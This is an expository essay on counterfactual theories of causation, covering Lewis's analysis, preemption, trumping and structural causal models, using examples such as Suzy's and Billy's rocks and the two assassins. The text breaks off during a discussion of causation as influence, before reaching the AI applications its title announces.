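# Counterfactual theories of causation, their preemption counterexamples, and the definitions of agency and incentives that rely on causal models

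## The question, the test cases and the notation

Counterfactual theories explain causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise. In the simplest version, a spark caused a fire if there would have been no fire without the spark. David Hume wrote down this idea in 1748, but he and later empiricists did little with it, chiefly because statements about what would have happened seemed too obscure to build on. That changed in the early 1970s, when philosophers worked out the conditions under which such statements are true. The best-known counterfactual theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), is the one David Lewis published in 1973.

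The simple counterfactual theory fails when a cause has a backup that would have produced the same effect. Philosophers have been trying to repair the theory, and computer scientists joined them around 2000. AI researchers have since used the same formal models to define what an agent is, what it has an incentive to do, and when it intends an outcome or harms someone.

### Actual causation and the but-for test

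The theories concern actual causation, the relation between particular events in a sentence such as "this throw caused that shattering". General claims such as "smoking causes cancer" are a different matter. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern contrasted that general claim with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. The general claim can be true even if David's tumour had another source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* gives events, facts and the values of variables as candidates for what actual causation relates.

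Lawyers used the phrase "actual causation" before philosophers, whose older name for it is "token causation". Baumgartner and Glynn (2013), in *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'*, write that the phrase became firmly established in philosophy with a 2000 book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They distinguish an actual cause from a merely potential one, such as a backup that could have caused the effect but did not.

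Legal responsibility often depends on that difference. In *Causes and Explanations* (2008; journal version 2005), Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing on a house. Fire A reaches the house first and burns it down, but fire B would certainly have destroyed it a little later. Halpern and Pearl, and by their account many juries, would still hold that fire A caused the damage.

According to *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases is whether the outcome would have happened but for the event in question. Philosophers call the underlying relation counterfactual dependence. E depends on C if E would not have happened had C not happened.

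The test works in most everyday cases. Gretta cracks an egg at eight o'clock, fries it and eats it. To apply the test, we keep the world as it was until just before eight, remove the cracking, and let events run on from there. Gretta then has no fried egg to eat, so her cracking the egg was a cause of her eating it.

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, finds it hard to see how the test could be wrong when it identifies something as a contributor, and says its fault is that it misses some causes. Some people doubt even the test's positive results, because some omissions pass it without seeming much like causes. But in most of the cases that drove the search for a better definition, the test misses a cause that seems obvious.

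### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy throws first, so her rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's rock then passes through the space where the bottle stood. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle.

Almost everyone who hears the story judges that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and that Billy's did not. By the but-for test, however, Suzy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it.

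The story comes from the philosopher Ned Hall and has become a standard test for definitions of causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls preemption cases the "bread and butter" of the literature and rejects one definition because it counts Billy's throw as a cause. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) uses the story as its first example, to show that an event can be a cause without the effect depending on it.

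### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation with a set of variables and an equation for each, stating how other variables fix its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s, but Pearl, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, among others, applied it to actual causation only around 2000. Lewis had stated his counterfactual theory in 1973 using possible worlds, complete ways things might have gone, without such equations. Putting his theory into equations means translating it, but makes the cases much easier to check.

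For the bottle, each variable takes the value 1 if something happens and 0 if it does not. ST stands for Suzy's throw and BT for Billy's, SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, BH for Billy's rock hitting the intact bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. The equations are:

- ST = 1
- BT = 1
- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

The sign ¬ means "not" and swaps 0 and 1, ∧ means "and" and takes the smaller of two values, and ∨ means "or" and takes the larger. Under the equations, Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits it. Solving the equations from the top gives what actually happens: ST = 1, BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0, BS = 1.

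The equals sign works here like an assignment in a computer program. The third equation gives SH the value of ST, so Suzy's rock would hit if she threw it and would not hit if she didn't. But changing SH would not change ST. If some outside force knocked Suzy's rock off course, that would not mean she had never thrown it.

In general, a model is a pair (S, F). The signature S lists the variables and the values each can take. It divides them into exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values the equations determine. F contains a function for each endogenous variable that computes its value from the values of the others. If the equations contain no loops, each setting of the exogenous variables, called a context, gives exactly one solution. The five equations above treat ST and BT as exogenous. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, only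 endogenous variables can be causes, so they make ST and BT endogenous by adding a background variable that determines whether the two people throw, which doesn't change the arithmetic.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and recomputes the rest of the model. To find out what would have happened without Suzy's throw, replace ST = 1 with ST = 0 and leave the other four equations alone:

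- ST = 0, by intervention
- BT = 1, as before
- SH = ST = 0
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH = 1 ∧ 1 = 1
- BS = SH ∨ BH = 0 ∨ 1 = 1

The bottle still shatters. In a model, a variable Y counterfactually depends on a variable X if some intervention that changes X from its actual value also changes Y from its actual value. Setting ST to 0, its only other value, leaves BS at 1, so the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw. Whether her rock hits the bottle does depend on her throw, because SH changes from 1 to 0.

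The same calculation for Billy's throw, with BT = 0 and ST = 1, gives SH = 1, BH = 0 and again BS = 1. The but-for test therefore wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause, and it does not distinguish her throw from Billy's.

An intervention can also set a variable in the middle of a process. Setting SH = 0 while leaving ST at 1 represents a case where Suzy throws but her rock misses. Here too, Billy's rock hits and BS = 1. Pearl calls such a change surgical because it cuts the link between SH and whatever normally determines it, and leaves everything earlier unchanged.

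The asymmetry between Suzy and Billy enters through the fourth equation, where BH depends on SH while SH does not depend on BH. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge a possible complaint that the modeller has thereby written the answer in, since what really stops Billy's rock from hitting an intact bottle is that the bottle has already shattered. They reply with a version indexed by time. Let T₁ = 1 if someone throws at moment 1, H₁ = 1 if a rock hits at that moment, and BS₁ = 1 if the bottle is in pieces by then, and likewise for later moments. The same two equations hold at every moment i:

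- Hᵢ = Tᵢ ∧ ¬BSᵢ₋₁
- BSᵢ = BSᵢ₋₁ ∨ Hᵢ

Neither equation depends on who threw the rock. The bottle starts whole, Suzy throws at moment 1 and Billy throws at moment 2. With both throws, H₁ = 1, BS₁ = 1 and H₂ = 0. Without Suzy's throw, H₁ = 0, BS₁ = 0 and H₂ = 1. BS₂ = 1 in both cases, so the but-for test again fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause, and a biased choice of variables does not explain the failure.

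### When both rocks hit at once

Now suppose that the two rocks reach the bottle at the same instant, each with enough force to break it. Three variables are enough for this variant:

BS = ST ∨ BT

If either throw had not happened, the other would still have shattered the bottle, so again the shattering depends on neither. But the intuitive verdict is different here. Halpern and Pearl think it reasonable to call both throws causes, but Lewis thought that nobody has a clear judgement about cases like this and that they are therefore poor tests of a theory.

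In a sense, the short equation also fits the original story, since there too the bottle shatters if and only if at least one of the two throws. A model with only these three variables cannot distinguish the case where Suzy's rock arrives first from the case where both rocks arrive together. Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model can single out one of two candidates only if it contains a variable whose value depends on which of them was the cause. They compare such a variable to evidence in court, where a prosecutor might show that one gunman and not another killed the victim by pointing to the side on which the bullet entered. In the bottle model, BH is such a variable. Halpern and Pearl also considered giving BS three values, for an intact bottle, one that Suzy's rock shattered and one that Billy's rock shattered, but thought that this "borders on cheating".

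### The kinds of case

Redundant causation covers cases in which the effect would still have happened without the cause. The table lists its main kinds. It also includes the switch, where the outcome is the same either way but people disagree about whether there is a cause.

| Kind of case | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | The backup process stops before the actual cause has finished its work. | One assassin fires; a second sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. |
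| Late preemption | The backup process stops only because the effect has already happened. | Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. |
| Symmetric overdetermination | Two sufficient causes both run to completion and neither cuts off the other. | Both rocks hit the bottle at once. |
| Trumping | Two sufficient processes both run to completion, but one seems to be the only cause because it takes priority. | A major and a sergeant shout the same order, and the soldiers obey the major. |
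| Switch | An event selects which of two routes leads to the same effect. | A lever sends a train down one of two tracks that rejoin before the station. |

### What it would mean to converge

Philosophers have repeatedly revised definitions of causation in response to counterexamples, and one worry is that this will never end. The same worry arose about definitions of knowledge after 1963, when Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Philosophers added further conditions, critics found new counterexamples, and some came to doubt that any such definition would succeed.

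Work on causation could be converging in more than one sense. The most obvious is that rival definitions pick out the same causes in the same cases, and in easy cases they often do. Halpern proved that any single event that passes the but-for test is also a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions, which are the two he and Pearl published in 2001 and 2005 and his own 2015 modification.

The definitions soon disagree after that. In an example from Dyrkolbotn, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full lethal dose, and Bob dies. The first two Halpern-Pearl definitions count Jane's dose as a cause, but the 2015 definition does not. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a lethal dose, the 2015 definition does count Jane's dose as a cause, which is odd because neither woman's actual conduct has changed.

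Even complete agreement on the standard cases might matter little. According to Baumgartner and Glynn, the philosopher Clark Glymour and colleagues argued in 2010 that these cases are very simple and make up a tiny fraction of possible causal structures, many of which have features that no simple case has.

Structural equations are now the most popular framework for counterfactual theories of causation, but theories outside that tradition rely on physical processes, mechanisms, probabilities or regularities. Definitions of causation have therefore not converged on one form, and the disputes go beyond details within a single framework. Even theories that agree on verdicts can differ in form. Michael Baumgartner defends a regularity theory that uses no counterfactuals, and he argues that it handles the cases at least as well as the best structural-equation definitions.

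A definition's purpose affects what counts as a fault in it. Ned Hall and L. A. Paul want to reduce causation to something non-causal, so they object to any analysis whose own terms include causal facts. Halpern and Pearl start from models that openly contain causal knowledge, which Hall and Paul would count as a failure, and use them to settle what caused what on a particular occasion. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and thinks the most one can show is that it is useful.

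A theory of causation may be useful for some purposes and not for others. According to Baumgartner and Glynn's summary of his paper, Hitchcock observed that simple counterfactual theories of memory, moral responsibility and dispositions all fail in cases of preemption and overdetermination, but that the theory of rational choice does not. His explanation is that we identify actual causes by reasoning back from an outcome to whatever was responsible for it, whereas we decide what to do by reasoning forward from each available act to its effects.

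## Lewis's 1973 analysis: causation as a chain of dependence

When Lewis published his theory, most philosophers who tried to define causation did so in terms of laws of nature. According to these regularity theories, a cause belongs to a set of conditions that, given the laws, together guarantee the effect but would not if any one of them were removed. Striking a match causes it to light because the strike, the dryness of the match and the oxygen around it together guarantee a flame, while the dryness and oxygen alone do not.

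Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, objected that such a set can include things that are not causes. Suppose the air pressure falls, a barometer's needle drops, and a storm follows. If only a fall in pressure could have moved the needle, and the fall was bound to bring a storm, then the needle's drop guarantees the storm. A regularity theory therefore counts the needle's drop as a cause of the storm. By the same reasoning, it counts the needle's drop as a cause of the fall in pressure, which reverses cause and effect.

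Regularity theories also wrongly count preempted causes as causes. Given the laws and the position of the bottle, Billy's well-aimed throw guaranteed that the bottle would end up broken, although his rock never touched it. Lewis had no proof that regularity theories were beyond repair, but he thought it was time to try something else.

### What would have happened

Counterfactuals had seemed obscure because nobody could say which background facts they rely on. When we say that a dry match would light if we struck it, we assume that oxygen would still be present, since the match wouldn't light without it. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, describes the difficulty that Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. The natural way to specify the facts we hold fixed, as whatever would still be true if we struck the match, is circular because it uses another counterfactual.

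Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and Lewis in 1973 avoided the circle by comparing possible worlds. One world is closer to the actual world than another if it resembles the actual world more, all things considered. Lewis wrote A □→ C for "if A were true, C would be true" and gave this condition:

A □→ C is true if and only if either there are no possible worlds where A is true, or some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

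If there are closest worlds where A is true, the condition requires C to be true in all of them. Lewis used the longer wording because there might be no closest worlds where A is true, only closer and closer ones without end. He required only that any two worlds be comparable in their closeness to the actual world, with ties allowed, and that no other world be as close to the actual world as it is to itself.

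Lewis deliberately left resemblance somewhat vague. Laws of nature count for a lot, but so does an exact match of particular facts over a long stretch of history, and a small violation of the laws may be outweighed by the longer match it allows.

### The ban on backtracking

A counterfactual analysis could still count the drop in the barometer's needle as a cause of the storm. We might reason that if the needle had not dropped, the pressure could not have fallen, so there would have been no storm. The storm would then depend on the needle. Philosophers call this reasoning backtracking because it goes from a change in one event to a change in its earlier causes.

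Lewis rejected the first step. He argued that in the closest world where the needle stays up, the pressure still falls and the storm still comes, but the barometer fails to register the drop. Because a barometer is small and delicate, a fault in it is a smaller departure from actuality than different weather. Such a fault also lets that world's history match ours until just before the needle should have moved.

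If the world is deterministic, meaning that the laws of nature allow only one future for any given past, that late change must violate those laws. But if we never allowed a violation, the slightest change to the present would require a different past all the way back, which Lewis thought absurd.

He could instead have stipulated that causes come before their effects. That would not have helped here, because the needle drops before the storm arrives. It would also have ruled out backward causation by definition, though some legitimate hypotheses in physics involve it.

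People do sometimes backtrack. Collins's example is someone who says that if he had jumped out of the window just now, there would have to have been a safety net. Collins takes the words "have to have been" as a sign that the speaker is using a non-standard reading.

Some philosophers deny that there are two readings. Coady (1999), in *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation*, discusses Tim Maudlin's example of a pool player who sinks the seven ball just before the cue ball drops into another pocket. Any shot that could have sunk the seven would also have sunk the cue ball, so an expert might say that if the cue ball had stayed up, the seven would not have gone in. If that is true in the ordinary sense, dependence does not guarantee causation. Michael McDermott answered that a counterfactual theory needs only two reasonable readings of such a sentence, and can then stipulate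 which one it uses. The barometer example seems to meet this modest requirement.

### The definitions

Lewis's analysis applies to particular events, such as flashes, battles and kisses. It has three steps:

- If c and e are distinct events that both happen, e causally depends on c if and only if e counterfactually depends on c.
- A causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events in which each event after the first causally depends on the one before it.
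- c is a cause of e if and only if there is a causal chain from c to e.

The general definition of dependence also covers events that do not happen, and it requires two counterfactuals. Let O(c) be the proposition that c occurs. Then e depends on c if O(c) □→ O(e) and ¬O(c) □→ ¬O(e). When both events happen, the first counterfactual is true because the actual world is the closest world to itself, so dependence reduces to the second, which is the but-for test.

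The word "distinct" excludes dependence that is not causal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry", not a cause of it.

A chain can have a single link, so anything that passes the but-for test is a cause. Longer chains can add causes that fail this test, because counterfactuals are not transitive. Collins compares close worlds to nearby towns. The nearest town with a cinema may have a bank, and the nearest town with a bank may have a church, but the nearest town with a cinema may not have a church. Likewise, e can depend on d, and d on c, without e depending on c.

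### The two assassins

Lewis used that gap to deal with preemption. Two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator. A fires, B sees this and holds his fire, and A's bullet kills the dictator. If A had not fired, B would have, so the death does not depend on A's shot.

A's bullet in mid-flight, after B has decided not to shoot, completes the chain. The bullet would not have been there if A had not fired. If the bullet had not been there, the dictator would have lived, because B had already given up. A's shot therefore caused the death in two steps.

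In a structural model, let A stand for A's shot, R for B's readiness to fire, F for B's shot, M for A's bullet in mid-flight and D for the death:

- A = 1
- R = 1
- F = R ∧ ¬A
- M = A
- D = M ∨ F

In the actual case, F = 0, M = 1 and D = 1. Setting A to 0 gives F = 1, M = 0 and D = 1, so M depends on A but D does not. Setting M to 0 while A stays at 1 gives F = 0 and D = 0, so D depends on M.

That last calculation shows why Lewis needed the ban on backtracking. If the bullet's absence meant that A had never fired, B would have fired instead and the dictator would have died anyway. D would no longer depend on M, and the chain would break. With the ban in place, A still fires and B still holds back, but the bullet is somehow not in flight.

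The intermediate event in the chain must happen after B gives up and before the dictator dies. A's finger tightening on the trigger comes too early, because B would have fired if it had not happened. No chain leads from B's taking aim to the death, because B gave up before anything he had started could affect it.

The method therefore fails if A's act kills the dictator with no intermediate event. According to Coady, Lewis later conceded this but did not think it urgent to get such cases right, because they go against how we take our world to work. Late preemption is a more serious problem. Billy's rock stays on course until the bottle shatters, so the shattering does not depend on any stage of the flight of Suzy's rock.

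Lewis also used chains to handle causes that work by chance. In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), he allowed e to depend on c if e would have been much less probable without c. He then imagined throwing a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one, which by luck produces the effect. Throwing the switch made the effect less likely but still caused it. It raised the chance of some intermediate event in the unreliable system, and that event raised the chance of the effect because the reliable system was already off.

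### The price of chains

On Lewis's definition, causation is transitive. If c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e, because the two chains of dependence join to form a longer one. Lewis thought causation had to be transitive. Historians often reason this way when they trace a war back through a series of causes to some early decision.

In Ned Hall's best-known counterexample, a boulder comes loose and hurtles towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. She would not have ducked if the boulder had not come loose. And if she had not ducked, with the boulder already on its way, it would have killed her. By Lewis's definition, the boulder's coming loose was therefore a cause of her survival, although it only endangered her.

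Coady borrows a similar case from Hartry Field. An enemy lights the fuse of a bomb in your apartment, a friend stamps it out, and you draw breath a moment after the bomb would have exploded. On Lewis's analysis, a chain of dependence runs from the lit fuse to your breath.

Douglas Ehring gives a different kind of counterexample. Someone throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the flame then ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame, and the purple flame caused the second fire, but the salts seem to have had nothing to do with it, since an ordinary yellow flame would also have started it.

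L. A. Paul replied that causes and effects are aspects of events, such as the flame's being purple or its being hot. The salts caused the flame's colour, while its heat started the second fire. The two causal claims then share no middle term, so no chain connects the salts to the fire. Cei Maslen reached a similar result by making the alternatives explicit. The salts caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow, but the presence of a flame rather than none caused the second fire.

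Neither distinction resolves the boulder case, because both steps involve the same aspect of the same event, contrasted with the same alternative. The boulder caused the hiker to duck rather than stay upright, and ducking rather than staying upright saved her.

Lewis accepted the consequence. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), he imagined a contest in which Black's threatening move provokes Red into a strong countermove, and Red wins. He was willing to say that Black's move caused Red's victory even if Red would have won anyway, much as historians say that a plan backfired. He thought we resist this conclusion because we confuse whether something was a cause with whether it made a difference in the end.

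This reply fits the boulder and bomb cases, where a threat causes the response that averts the harm. It is less persuasive for the salts, which posed no threat, and Paul's explanation seems better there.

But Lewis's reply leaves a difficulty even for the boulder. If we leave out the variable for B's shot and take his readiness for granted, the assassins' equations become M = A and D = M ∨ ¬A. The hiker's equations are K = L and S = K ∨ ¬L, where L stands for the boulder's coming loose, K for her ducking and S for her survival. The two pairs of equations are the same except for the letters, but people readily say that A's shot caused the death and hesitate to say that the boulder caused the survival. A definition based only on the links in these two models must treat both cases alike. Some later authors, including Hitchcock, have given up transitivity.

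### Did preemption ever refute the but-for test?

The simple but-for analysis, which doesn't use chains, gives the intuitive answer about the boulder, but almost everyone rejects it because of preemption. Coady and Robert Northcott defend it for different reasons.

Coady claims that there is "no such thing as preemption". His argument depends on what counts as the same event. Lewis had noted that if Socrates had fled and a lion had eaten him, he would still have died, but the death he actually died would not have occurred. Coady goes further, arguing that a phrase like "the dictator's death" can refer to several events in the same place at the same time. One could have happened with a different bullet, while another is fragile, meaning that it could only have happened when and how it did.

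If we mean the first event, it depends on neither assassin, and Coady treats the case as ordinary overdetermination. If we mean the fragile event, it depends on A's shot, which makes the shot an ordinary but-for cause. He thinks we see preemption only when we confuse the two events. Some experiments support his account of how people think. *A question of detail* (2021) reports that people's counterfactual judgments match their choice of actual cause when the questions are about the specific event that happened, and differ from it only when the questions are less specific.

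However, fragile events have too many causes. Collins repeats Lewis's example of a man who eats pudding and then drinks a poison that kills more slowly on a full stomach. Without the pudding he would have died sooner and less painfully, so the fragile death depends on the pudding, though eating it did not cause him to die. Coady can say that context determines which event we mean, but then much of what counts as a cause is determined by context rather than by the analysis.

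The best answer to Coady is a case he raises himself. Charley sets out to kill Edgar. Cecil, who had the same plan, sees this and lets Charley do it. Edgar dies and has a funeral. Without Charley's decision, Cecil would have killed Edgar, and the funeral might have taken place at the same time and in exactly the same way. The funeral would then not depend on Charley's decision, even under a very fragile description.

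Coady considers an event that could not have had different sources, but he recognises that critics may consider its connection to the cause logical rather than causal. Failing that, he argues that perfectly matching funerals are unusual and that our intuition about them may be a mistake carried over from more familiar cases. This commits him to the implausible claim that Charley's decision caused Edgar's death but not the funeral held because of that death.

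In *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, Northcott (2021) accepts that the effect does not depend on the preempting event and concludes that the event was not a cause. He argues that controlled experiments and most other scientific methods look for things that make a difference, and that the simple counterfactual theory explains why causal knowledge is so useful. He also tested people's intuitions about cases with backups by having about 40 people rate each causal claim from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

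| Causal claim | Backup | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| A meteorite caused a window to shatter. | A second meteorite was just behind it. | 2.24 |
| A hotel guest's returned coupon enabled a new guest to get a free drink. | The receptionist had plenty of other coupons. | 5.59 |
| A fielder's catch prevented a baseball from reaching the moon. | Gravity would have brought the ball down. | 5.80 |
| A small country's surprise attack caused a war. | Its larger enemy was about to invade. | 5.02 |
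| Bad weather ended a match early and caused the leading player's victory. | He would have won soon afterwards. | 4.62 |

Only the meteorite case prompts the same intuition as the bottle story. Northcott argues that the five cases have the same structure, so we must reject some of these intuitions, and he rejects the one about the meteorite. He thinks it is a good rule of thumb to call something a cause if it would normally produce the effect, because backups are rare in everyday life. When a story makes the outcome seem inevitable, he argues, we stop following the rule and judge correctly. He compares the meteorite intuition to an optical illusion, which can persist after we know better.

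Northcott's results show that intuition does not support a definition that counts every preempting event as a cause, but they leave open which intuitions are mistaken. He concedes in a footnote that the data also fit the opposite reading, on which people are wrong about the coupon, the baseball, the war and the match. The claims also differ in kind, with one about enabling and another about preventing. Switching between causing and preventing moved the ratings by almost 2.5 points.

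Northcott's choice therefore relies mainly on the appeal to science. Scientists need to know what would change if they intervened, but counterfactual dependence is enough for that. If actual causation is a separate relation, as Halpern and Hitchcock propose, scientists can use counterfactual dependence without denying that the first meteorite broke the window. Northcott discusses that option and is unsure how to weigh it against his own, which he prefers because it keeps the concept of causation simple.

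## Late preemption, trumping and Lewis's two repairs, 1986 to 2004

Lewis, unlike Northcott, never doubted that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter. But under his 1973 definition, the throw counts as a cause only if some event between it and the shattering links the two, as A's bullet in flight linked A's shot to the dictator's death.

The flight of Suzy's rock can't supply that link. If the rock vanished a millimetre from the bottle, Suzy and Billy would both still have thrown, because Lewis bans backtracking. Billy's rock would then reach the bottle and break it.

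### A different shattering

Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken a moment later and probably into different pieces. If any difference in time or manner makes a different event, the actual shattering would not have happened without her throw. Billy's throw seems to have made no such difference, so it would not count as a cause. This solution treats the shattering as fragile, in the sense that Coady calls a death fragile.

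Lewis thought the solution was sometimes exactly right. If nobody had hanged the outlaw Ned Kelly, he would still have died sooner or later, but it would have been a different death, as with Socrates.

But the bottle would have shattered at almost the same time and in almost the same way, and we don't usually count such small differences as making a new event. Lewis once moved a seminar talk from October to December. The delay must have changed the discussion a good deal, but he thought he was postponing the talk, not cancelling it and giving another. Anyone who counts the December talk as the same event can't consistently count a slightly later shattering as a new one just because a theory of causation needs it to be.

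Fragile events also have too many causes, as the example of the pudding and the poison showed. Lewis added that even a distant planet's gravity slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock, and so the shattering. The gravity of Billy's rock, flying behind Suzy's, does the same. Billy's throw then counts as a cause of the fragile shattering, which is the result that fragility was meant to avoid.

### Quasi-dependence

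In 1986 Lewis cautiously endorsed another repair. It relies on the thought that causation is intrinsic, meaning that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. Billy and his rock are no part of the process that runs from Suzy's hand to the bottle, so their presence should not affect whether that process is causal. The argument has four steps:

- Take the actual process from Suzy's throw to the shattering.
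- Find a possible case, under the same laws, that contains a duplicate of this process but no Billy.
- In that case the shattering depends on the throw, so the duplicate process is causal.
- The two processes are alike in themselves and obey the same laws, so the actual process is causal too.

Lewis said that the actual shattering quasi-depends on Suzy's throw. He suggested redefining a causal chain so that each event either depends or quasi-depends on the one before it. Billy's throw doesn't qualify as a cause, because his rock never hits the bottle and there is no complete process from his throw to the shattering that could be duplicated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another advantage is that quasi-dependence can handle the two assassins in a single step, by removing B from the story, so preemption no longer forces anyone to accept that causation is transitive.

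By 2004, Lewis had five reasons for calling quasi-dependence a bad idea. One involves a world whose laws let flying objects make small random jumps. In the first case, Suzy and Billy throw exactly similar rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it. One sequence of events in this case consists of Billy's throw, his rock's flight until just before it reaches the bottle's location, the impact of Suzy's rock, and the shattering. In the second case, Suzy is absent, and Billy's rock makes a little jump just before it hits the bottle. The sequence from his throw to the shattering matches the one in the first case, and here the shattering depends on his throw. The shattering in the first case therefore quasi-depends on Billy's throw, which wrongly counts his throw as a cause.

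Collins gives an example that needs no strange laws. In a long row of dominoes, the last one falls because the second one did. In a second case, someone removes all but the first two and last two dominoes, topples the first so that the second falls, and later pushes over the second-to-last so that the last falls. The falls of the second and last dominoes can exactly match those in the full row, but in this case neither caused the other. Collins concludes that the duplicate must include all the causal intermediaries. That is surely right, but a definition of causation with this condition already relies on the idea of a cause.

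Another of Lewis's reasons is that causation might not be intrinsic in every possible world. Occasionalists believe that God is a third party to every causal relation between natural events. If they were right, whether a spark caused a fire would depend on God as well as on the spark and the fire. Lewis thought that an analysis of the concept of causation should allow for such a world.

### The major and the sergeant

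Lewis had once assumed that all preemption works by cutting, meaning that something interrupts the backup process before it is complete. In 2000, Jonathan Schaffer showed that preemption can also happen without cutting, in cases he called trumping. The best-known example comes from Bas van Fraassen.

A major and a sergeant are shouting orders at some soldiers. The soldiers know that if the orders conflict, they must obey the major, who has the higher rank. Both officers shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers hear both and advance. If either officer had been silent, the soldiers would still have advanced on the other's order. But since they obey the superior officer, it seems that they advance because of the major's order and not the sergeant's.

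Something we can't see might be cutting short the process that the sergeant's order starts. Perhaps hearing the major blocks a signal in each soldier's brain, so that the sergeant's order never has its usual effect. Lewis admits that nobody knows whether this happens, but he thinks it at least possible that there is no such block.

In Schaffer's own example, a law of magic makes whatever happens at midnight match the first spell cast the day before. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at six, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Merlin's spell seems to be the cause, because it came first. Schaffer stipulates that the spells act at a distance, with no events between the casting and midnight, so there is no chain of events to cut.

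The 1973 definition fails here because the prince would have become a frog without Merlin's spell, and there are no intermediate events from which to build a chain. Quasi-dependence fails because it counts both the sergeant's order and the major's order as causes. If the sergeant's process is complete, it duplicates the process in a case where the major says nothing. The advance depends on the sergeant's order in that case, so it quasi-depends on his order in the original case. The same reasoning applies to the major. Lewis also concluded that causation may not be intrinsic even in the actual world, since for all we know soldiers really do obey orders in this way.

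Philosophers still disagree about whether trumping is a kind of preemption or a kind of overdetermination. On this controversy, Bernstein's *David Lewis' Theories of Causation and their Influence* cites a 2011 paper by Hitchcock and her own 2015 paper. Part of the disagreement is about what "preemption" means. In 1997 Murali Ramachandran held that in every genuine case of preemption the preempted process fails to run its full course. On that view, trumping cannot be preemption. Lewis counts a case as preemption if one candidate caused the effect and the other did not, whatever the mechanism.

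But that verdict is also disputed. According to Bernstein, Schaffer denied that the wizards' case is overdetermination on the grounds that only Merlin's spell is the cause, which an opponent would question. In the soldiers' case, the asymmetry is that the soldiers would have obeyed the major if the officers had disagreed. An opponent can accept this and still hold that, since the officers agreed, both orders made the soldiers act. This is harder to argue about the wizards, because the law gives an effect only to the first spell. If trumping is overdetermination, then quasi-dependence was right to count both orders as causes, and Lewis loses one of his five reasons for abandoning it.

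### Causation as influence

Lewis's next theory returned to fragility without assuming that events themselves are fragile. L. A. Paul had shown how to do this in 1998. On her proposal, e causally depends on c if, without c, e would not have occurred or would have occurred later than it did. The shattering depends on Suzy's throw because the throw hastened it, and we need not decide whether a later shattering would have been the same event.

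The proposal treats whatever hastens an event as a cause, but not whatever delays it. Lewis and Paul both preferred to count anything that changes when the event happens as a cause. Lewis then questioned why only time should matter, and also counted anything that changes how the event happens.

Lewis also stopped comparing the actual cause only with its absence. The closest world without Suzy's throw might contain a throw just different enough to count as another event, with almost the same effects. To avoid having to say where one event stops and another begins, he considered a range of "alterations" of the event. An alteration of an event is either a very fragile version of it or a very fragile alternative similar to it. The event exactly as it happened is one of its alterations.

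With O(c) again meaning that c occurs, the definition of causation as influence is as follows:

- An actual event c influences a distinct actual event e if and only if there is a substantial range c₁, c₂, … of different, not-too-distant alterations of c, including the actual one, and a range e₁, e₂, … of alterations of e, not all the same, such that O(cᵢ) □→ O(eᵢ) for every i.
- c causes e if and only if there is a chain of influence from c to e.

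Lewis compares this to exploring a complicated machine by wiggling one part and seeing which other parts move. We can't wiggle a past event, but we can ask what else would have changed if it had happened a little differently.

To test the definition on the bottle, suppose that Suzy throws at time s = 0, that Billy throws at b = 0.5, and that each rock takes one second to arrive. The bottle then shatters at time

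t = min(s, b) + 1,

which gives t = 1. If Suzy throws 0.2 seconds earlier, t falls to 0.8, and if she throws 0.2 seconds later, t rises to 1.2. If Billy throws 0.2 seconds earlier or later, t is still 1. Changes of manner follow the same pattern. If Suzy throws a heavier rock, or aims at the neck of the bottle instead of the side, the bottle breaks differently, but the same changes to Billy's throw make almost no difference.

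Altering Billy's throw does make some difference to the shattering, because his rock exerts a slight pull. We might ignore that difference, as we ignore a little dust when we call a box empty. But if the two throws are nearly identical, removing Suzy's would also make only a tiny difference. Lewis thinks his definition can deal with this because altering her throw still changes the shattering far more than altering Billy's. Influence comes in degrees, so Suzy's throw is "much more of a cause", though we talk as if the difference were all-or-nothing.

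The officers differ even more clearly. Changing one order at a time gives these results:

| Major's order | Sergeant's order | What the soldiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | Advance | Advance |
| Take cover | Advance | Take cover |
| Retreat | Advance | Retreat |
| Advance | Take cover | Advance |
| Advance | Retreat | Advance |

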